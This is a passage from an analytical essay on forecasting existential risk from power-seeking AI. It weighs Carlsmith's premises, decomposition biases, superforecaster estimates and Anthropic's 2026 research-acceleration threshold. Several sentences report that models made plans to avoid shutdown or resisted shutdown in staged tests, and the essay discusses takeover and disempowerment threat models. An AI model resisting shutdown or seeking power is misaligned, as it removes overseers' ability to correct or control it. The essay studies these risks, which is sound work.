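The estimates themselves are judgments, because no formula turns the considerations behind them into a percentage. Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty 40% partly because training might remove most tendencies to seek power and testing might catch many of the rest. Reasons for a higher estimate are that a system might hide its goals, or a company under competitive pressure might release one it didn't trust. Carlsmith reports that his overall estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

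### Which premises anyone can check

The timelines premise is the easiest to check, and the evidence now strongly favours it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists arrival dates for transformative AI predicted by several forecasters, models and surveys, ranging from 2027 to 2047. It defines transformative AI as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, which is stricter than Carlsmith's definition. AI has already solved a famous problem in mathematics, and in tests some models have made plans to avoid shutdown, so systems close to Carlsmith's description probably exist now.

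The incentives premise also looks close to settled. Carlsmith doubted it mainly because specialised systems might together do most jobs without needing to plan or understand their situation. Developers have since built agents that carry out long tasks, and METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A company that gave up such systems would fall behind its competitors.

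Researchers can test parts of the alignment premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as claims that are easier to check against existing systems, including that AI systems can distinguish training from use, develop goals that conflict with people's, and seek power to achieve them. The staged tests in which models resisted shutdown provide evidence about these claims. But Carlsmith's premise compares how hard it will be to build two kinds of system, and researchers can't directly measure that difficulty for systems more capable than today's.

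Asking experts doesn't settle the alignment premise either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off AI systems that behaved badly. Most (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, so the percentages may not represent the field. Still, they suggest that people skilled at building AI disagree about whether it will seek power.

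People could check the high-impact failures premise after the fact, because a trillion dollars of damage would be hard to miss. By Carlsmith's figures, that much damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than that of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A run of smaller failures before then could make the premise more or less likely, since it would show that AI systems misbehave but would also give people a reason to fix those systems.

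The disempowerment premise could be confirmed only when it was too late to use the answer. History provides some indirect evidence. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have. He is less encouraged by the response to climate change, where clear warnings were not enough. None of these cases required people to contain something that was actively working against them.

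The catastrophe premise depends partly on ethics. People could observe what AI systems did after taking power, but not how much value the resulting future had.

If the timelines and incentives premises are treated as certain and the other estimates stay the same, the result is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

The estimate nearly doubles, but the least checkable premises haven't changed, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from them. Anyone whose low estimate depended on AI being far off should raise it for the same reason.

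This calculation is a little too simple, because it treats the early arrival of APS systems the same as their arrival at any time by 2070. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment was that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive after six years, researchers have had less time, and 40% may be too low. But researchers can now study real systems instead of imagining them, which may help.

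The result is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Lowering every estimate by ten percentage points reduces the product to about 1.6%, while raising every estimate by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to about 13%, roughly eight times as much. Few people could defend 40% against 30% or 50% on any of these questions. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high estimates for each premise, he got results from about 1% to 40%.

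### What experiments on decomposition found

Decomposition can help even when the parts are guesses. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. For each question, they randomly assigned some people to estimate the answer directly and others to estimate parts that multiply to give it. The table gives the average error for seven of the ten questions, measured as how many times too high or too low the answers were, so 1 is perfect.

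| Quantity | Estimated directly | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |

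Splitting the question helped most when the answer was a very large number of a size people were unfamiliar with. Six of the ten answers had seven or more digits, and people who split the question did better on five of these, though two of the five differences could easily have been due to chance. The other four answers had four digits or fewer, and splitting made the estimates worse for three of them.

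The Argentine immigrants question shows how decomposition can make an estimate worse. People disagreed about each part as much as about the answer itself, so splitting the question gave them several hard problems instead of one, and their errors multiplied. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that decomposition works best when the answer is hard to estimate directly, the parts are easier than the whole, and errors in the parts don't all tend in the same direction.

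The risk of AI catastrophe meets the requirement of being hard to estimate directly, but it is less clear that its parts are easier to estimate. People estimating car accidents could draw on everyday experience of cars and drivers, whereas nobody has experienced the conditions under which Carlsmith's disempowerment premise would apply. His 40% estimate for that premise may be no more reliable than a direct guess at the overall risk.

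Errors in the parts probably go in the same direction. Field found that people who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could turn them off and that the risks were overstated. Other respondents tended to hold the opposite views together. Someone who is too optimistic about one of Carlsmith's premises is therefore likely to be too optimistic about others.

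Suppose we multiply six estimates, each too high or too low by a factor of 1.2. If the directions of the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If all six errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of about 3.

Splitting the question didn't eliminate overconfidence either. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. People who split the question expected 33% to be that close, and 9% were.

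MacGregor and Armstrong tested estimates of quantities, and nobody can run the same test on probabilities of an AI catastrophe, so their results are only indirect evidence about Carlsmith's method. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an estimate is better just because it is built from parts.

### How splitting can raise or lower an estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people judge an event more likely when its possible forms are spelled out. In one experiment, a group put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its average answers added up to 73%. Similarly, the probabilities Tetlock's experts gave for detailed scenarios about Canada added up to far more than 100%.

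Listing the ways AI could cause harm could inflate estimates of AI risk. Carlsmith lists many ways an AI system might gain power, including hacking, stealing money, persuading people and developing weapons. He also discusses obstacles to each, but a reader who goes through the list may come away more worried simply because the dangers are easier to imagine. A list of ways people might stop such a system could have the opposite effect.

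Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that splitting an event into many necessary steps tends to make its estimated probability too low, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". A standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver described six stages that Trump would have to get through. A 50% chance at each gave an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

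One unlikely event doesn't show that 2% was wrong, but the method could fail. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 20% chance. His chance at each stage, considered alone, would be 50%. But his chance of getting through all six would be half of 0.8⁶ plus half of 0.2⁶, or about 13%. Someone who kept using 50% for the later stages would be ignoring the evidence from Trump's early successes that he was a strong candidate.

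Carlsmith recognises this problem and two related ones. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give more than 53% to an argument with six premises, or 28% to one with twelve. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, as with the system built out of curiosity.

Both effects can occur at once, because forecasters add the probabilities of alternative ways something could happen but multiply the probabilities of necessary steps. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which outcome someone splits up, and how. If human survival required six things to go right, and each had an 80% chance given that the earlier ones had gone right, survival would have only a 26% chance. Carlsmith's six premises describe what must happen for a catastrophe, so multiplying their probabilities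 makes catastrophe look unlikely.

Nate Soares made a similar criticism of Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low.

Carlsmith checked the result with a shorter argument that combined the six premises into three. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of about 4.6%. He also restated both versions as arguments that people would avoid catastrophe. All of these gave roughly the same answer, but Carlsmith admits that the check was weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original premises. A better check would be to have different people judge different versions without seeing the others.

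In a reply to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith points out that estimating a claim without splitting it into parts can hide how many things have to be true. If a catastrophe requires six uncertain events, someone who imagines it as a single vivid story may overlook several of them. Comparing a direct estimate with a decomposed one can expose mistakes in either, although it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

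### What superforecasters thought of the premises

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares his 2021 estimates with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023.

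| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Multiplying the probabilities through the high-impact failures premise gives fairly close results, 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Most of the difference in their final estimates comes from the probability that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith put at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%.

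Splitting the question into parts helps by showing that the superforecasters thought very harmful AI failures were quite possible. Someone who saw only their final numbers might think they had dismissed the idea of dangerous AI. But the largest disagreement is about a premise that nobody can test directly beforehand. Superforecasters' practice at predicting governments is relevant to it, but none of that practice involved AI systems that had just caused a trillion dollars of damage and were still trying to gain power.

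Carlsmith regards the disputed catastrophe premise as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Without that premise, the estimates still differ about tenfold, at 5.4% and 0.5%.

The superforecasters' direct estimate that all six premises were true was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. Some of them may have made the mistakes Yudkowsky describes, but multiplying medians can produce such a gap even when everyone is consistent. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives them 90% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 90%, and the third gives both 20%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median is 18%. But the median estimate for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

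The superforecasters' answers may also be inconsistent with each other. They gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but gave artificial general intelligence only 40%. Both numbers could be right because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but didn't move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their long-range forecasts. He also suggested that their advantage might lie in how they weigh considerations, which is harder to explain than the considerations themselves. If so, splitting up the argument doesn't remove the need for a skilled judge.

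### Looking for earlier signs

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find questions that will be answered sooner and would still change people's minds about AI catastrophe. These questions can be about events that would make a catastrophe seem more or less likely, whereas Carlsmith's premises are necessary steps in an argument.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would greatly change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and which further events would matter if those happened. The answers form a tree of possible futures, with a probability of catastrophe at the end of each branch. They then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters to judge them.

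They compared the questions by estimating the value of the information each would provide. A question scores well if its answer would change a forecaster's estimate a lot and both answers are reasonably likely. Suppose Alice gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 20%, as they should, since she can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average.

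Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. The most informative question overall was about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffective response. Another was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Both resemble small versions of Carlsmith's premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment.

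The best question scored only 6.3% of what the forecasters would gain from knowing whether the catastrophe would happen, and the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. These numbers are rough because they come from only eight forecasters making quick judgments about unlikely events. The scores also measure how much the forecasters expect to change their minds. Nobody yet knows whether they will change them as they predicted, or whether that would make them more accurate.

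*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's 2023 project with 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each side had to summarise the other's view.

The groups remained far apart. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 barely moved from 0.1%, and the worried group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected.

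The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for near-term questions and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They concluded that any one near-term question could explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement. They didn't ask how people would respond to several answers together, so the combined effect could be larger.

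Arithmetic explains part of this. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will raise that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics must therefore consider any event that would alarm them unlikely, even if it might change their minds a great deal.

The groups also needed different evidence to change their minds. The worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Some popular questions were easy to check, but their answers would have changed few minds about the risk in either group. These included whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps on its own, and whether American economic growth would average more than 4% a year until 2030.

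People can also agree on how to settle a question and still have very different events in mind when they predict how they would react. Asked about an AI system that resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine something that meets the wording of the question but does little harm.

The groups agreed about more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance at most economically relevant mental work by then. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median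 answer of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the worried group.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of the remaining disagreement to beliefs well beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics generally considered a poor way to forecast. Such a sceptic gives little weight to a step in Carlsmith's argument until someone demonstrates it in a real system.

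## What an unpractised judgment can be used for

How much support a judgment needs depends partly on how it will be used. A student who suspects that AI is dangerous can choose a career on that basis and lose a few years if the suspicion is wrong. A legislature needs more support to shut down a laboratory, because its mistake would harm other people.

### Four uses

People can use a judgment about AI risk to guide their own beliefs, ask others to defer to them, publish a probability, or justify a law.

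An unpractised judgment needs the least support when someone uses it to guide their own beliefs, because nobody else has to accept the result and everyone has to have some attitude to the future. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private uses of this kind.

Anyone who asks others to defer to their judgment needs evidence of skill, and nobody has such evidence for estimating the probability of extinction. This applies equally to someone who puts it at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 10%.

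A published probability falls in between. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to odds on the Kentucky Derby, which readers can accept or ignore. The forecaster should explain where the number came from and what it measures, but people often repeat the number without the explanation. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times smaller.

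A single document can also use the same number in two ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. A note explains that the figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The discussion then points out that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable and would probably require someone to reduce it. Comparing the 10% with the limits in those frameworks would be much safer if it had come from counting accidents.

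Laws need the most support because they bind people who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that stopped companies from releasing open models would have to explain the sacrifice to the people who benefit from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to treat this principle as a matter of degree, since they say that forecasts behind lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, don't have to satisfy every reasonable person. Applied strictly, the principle would also rule out many interest rate decisions and pandemic rules, because reasonable people reject the forecasts behind them.

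### Whether the sceptical argument favours low estimates

Nobody has practised judging that AI is safe, either. Someone who puts the risk this century at 0.001% has no more experience of advanced AI to draw on than someone who puts it at 50%, and confidently claiming that the risk is negligible takes just as much skill.

Admitting this should move extreme estimates the most, just as allowing for a flawed argument does. Suppose one person says 0.01% but concedes a one-in-ten chance that a colleague who says 10% is the better judge. The first person's estimate should then be

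0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%,

which is a hundred times higher. If the colleague makes the same concession in return, the colleague's estimate falls only from 10% to 9%. Near-certainty of doom is also fragile. Someone who says 99% and makes this concession to the person who says 0.01% has to raise the chance of survival from 1% to about 11%.

How much to concede has to depend on how good the colleague's reasons are, since the calculation doesn't determine it. Someone who gave every frightening prediction a one-in-ten chance of being right would soon fear many things without good reason.

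Narayanan and Kapoor don't always apply their doubts in both directions. They say that even the superforecasters' estimates may be vast overestimates, and that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The second claim is itself a forecast about AI catastrophe, of a kind nobody has practised making. A reader commented under the essay that if such forecasts are unreliable, the case against restriction is uncertain too. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue for their claim about restriction in a later essay, as their own standard requires.

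### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason for treating high estimates more harshly. They list several ways forecasters might exaggerate the risk: people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high estimate can signal commitment to AI safety, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. In a note, they acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive, but leave them out mainly because the people who want to restrict AI rely on high estimates and so have to defend those estimates. If anyone demanded restrictive laws on the basis of low estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would want those to face the same scrutiny.

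This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to make the case for a law, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. A court that acquits someone of theft for lack of proof hasn't found that the person is honest, and a shopkeeper may still sensibly watch them. A reader who hears only why people might overestimate the risk will end up with too low an estimate, even if every reason is sound. AI companies and their investors also have an obvious motive to believe their products are safe.

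People who favour restrictions can reply that permitting development is also a choice, and that it may have victims. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and little to the wider public. Most of the people who would suffer from a mistake are therefore not the ones making it, and few of them have agreed to take the risk.

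This reply shows that a government can't escape responsibility by leaving companies alone, but that isn't enough reason to make companies prove their products safe, because restrictions have victims too. Sarma and colleagues mention small firms that can't afford to comply with regulations, defensive uses of AI that rules might cripple, and research that nobody ever starts. The last of these can't be counted. Possible victims also can't be enough to justify a ban, because people can imagine victims of any invention.

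Countries already assign the burden of proof differently for different activities. A drug company usually has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while a book publisher doesn't have to show anything. Research on forecasting can't settle whether AI should be treated more like medicines or books. But it seems fair to require stronger evidence for stricter rules, so that requiring companies to report accidents takes much less evidence than banning the training of new models.

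### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

Some people go further and treat ignorance as a reason for calm. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He argued that AI catastrophe is a distant possibility, like every other future, and concluded that society should "take the plunge".

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* by imagining that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what would happen, and hardly anybody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, one of which is killing everyone, wouldn't justify putting the risk at 1%, because the items aren't equally likely and anyone could halve the estimate by thinking of another hundred.

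Past frequencies don't support Cowen's argument either. Alexander points out that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since it began farming, which suggests a risk near zero. But on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one, and by Alexander's account the earlier species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Someone who prefers one of these comparisons has to argue for it.

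Cowen also made a better point, which Alexander doesn't really answer. Destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that keep a society going, so people who argue about the future for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism. This resembles the finding that people judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Cowen's point is a good reason to lower an estimate that someone reached by imagining disasters, but not to lower it to almost nothing.

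Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, even though they can't rule one out. So being unable to rule something out is no reason to act on it.

Alexander's alien example differs from the sceptics' because astronomers in his story have seen the ship, so both sides can be right about their own example. AI falls somewhere between the two. Companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people, and some models have resisted shutdown in staged tests. That is much more evidence than anyone has for an alien invasion, but nobody has yet observed a system that could take control from humanity. General remarks about uncertainty can't resolve the disagreement, which is about how much the existing evidence shows.

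### One decision at 0.1% and at 10%

A hundredfold disagreement about risk sometimes makes no difference to what a government should do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and that a government is considering two policies. Independent testing of AI systems would cost $500 million and reduce the risk by one-hundredth of its size. A pause in development would cost $500 billion and reduce the risk by a fifth.

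| Policy | Cost | Expected benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Expected benefit if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Pause | $500 billion | $20 billion | $2,000 billion |

Testing is worth its cost at either estimate of the risk, so the government can go ahead with it without deciding which estimate is right. The pause is worth its cost only if the risk is above 2.5%, so that decision depends on a risk nobody has practised estimating.

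Other assumptions can matter as much as the probability. If extinction is a hundred times worse than losing a year's output, the pause is worth its cost at any risk above 0.025%, so both estimates support it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of reasoning, because someone who considers extinction bad enough can use a tiny probability to justify almost anything. If they are right that restrictions would increase the risk, the pause is a mistake at both estimates, and a worse one at 10%. Sarma and colleagues think policymakers have made little use of forecasts partly because a government can't learn from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend instead asking forecasters what would happen under different policies.

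### Ways of acting on a weak judgment

A government could use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A range of 0.1% to 10% is enough to approve the testing programme in the example. It leaves the pause undecided, because 2.5% lies inside the range. The government would need a further rule, such as avoiding the worst outcome or putting the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. The width of the range is also a judgment. Sarma and colleagues note that models of AI progress already express uncertainty with wide distributions, but the models' results still depend heavily on their assumptions.

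Governments can also choose policies that help across many estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to adopt policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Sarma and colleagues suggest building technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. They contrast these with policies that make sense only on certain timelines, such as imposing strict safety requirements in the near future if advanced AI will come soon, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it won't.

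These policies are the easiest to defend, but they may be too weak. In the example, testing reduces a 10% risk only to 9.9%. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether policies should also have to be good enough if the risk is high, and few inexpensive policies would be. A government that adopts only policies everyone can accept is in effect acting on the lowest estimate of the risk.

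Scenario planning requires less agreement about probabilities. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, recommend preparing for the early arrival of advanced AI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. Those planners decide how they would respond without first agreeing on how likely the war is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation. Someone still has to judge which scenarios are plausible, but it is easier to judge that something deserves a plan than to choose between a probability of 1% and one of 3%. An unused plan also usually does less harm than an unnecessary ban.

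Governments can also decide in advance which observable events would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering the assumption of slow progress when AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. In their view, security measures should respond to what a system can do, even before its release, while help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs. Governments still have to build those programmes beforehand, because retraining and benefits can take years to set up.

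They warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and policy barely changed each time. It is hard to specify the right trigger event in advance, and people argue about what it means once it happens. A trigger also comes too late if the event happens only after the danger has begun. Anthropic faced this problem in November 2026.

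### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so a combined measure of computing power and efficiency that had been growing ninefold a year, for example, would have to grow about 81-fold.

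On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed over two weeks. In its 26 October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. According to a document dated 9 November, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. This is compatible with the 10 November statement, which was about the pace of progress across models rather than any single model.

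METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than twofold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. After METR published its assessment of progress up to October, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed it, although METR's range of estimates extended well below two.

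A sceptic would want to see the forecast, but Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it kept METR from publishing material that included forecasts for future models. Independent checking matters here because most public information about AI and its risks comes from the companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress as much as they feared new safety measures.

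This judgment is much easier to check than a forecast of extinction. Anthropic regularly trains new models, so it can compare each one with what it expected and learn from the difference. A sceptic can fairly ask for a record of those comparisons. That record includes the company's admission that it missed an earlier acceleration, which suggests that it has not always erred towards alarm. If publishing the forecasts would help competitors, Anthropic could give dated copies to an outside reviewer, who could later report how accurate they were.

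Someone more worried about AI would object to waiting for observations. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, so a rule that counted only observed results would always take effect late. The policy allows for this by counting expected progress and requiring only a plausible link to automation. Someone with this worry would also want equally good evidence for a claim that the threshold had *not* been met. METR (2026) applied similar scrutiny in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it did not account for a possible substantial acceleration before full automation.

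What both sides demand of the judgment depends on what it is used to justify. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, work on ambitious security projects, test its models more systematically for dangerous tendencies and publish reports for outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, describes a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap, although the policy says these goals are not hard commitments. An honest expectation is enough to justify these measures, because most of them would be useful even if the expected acceleration never came, and Anthropic bears most of the cost.

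The policy also recommends much more for the whole industry, including a strong argument from each developer that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations by itself. A government that imposed them on every developer would restrict companies that had no part in Anthropic's judgment and can't see the evidence for it. The government would need the forecasts, or at least an independent reviewer free to say what was in them.
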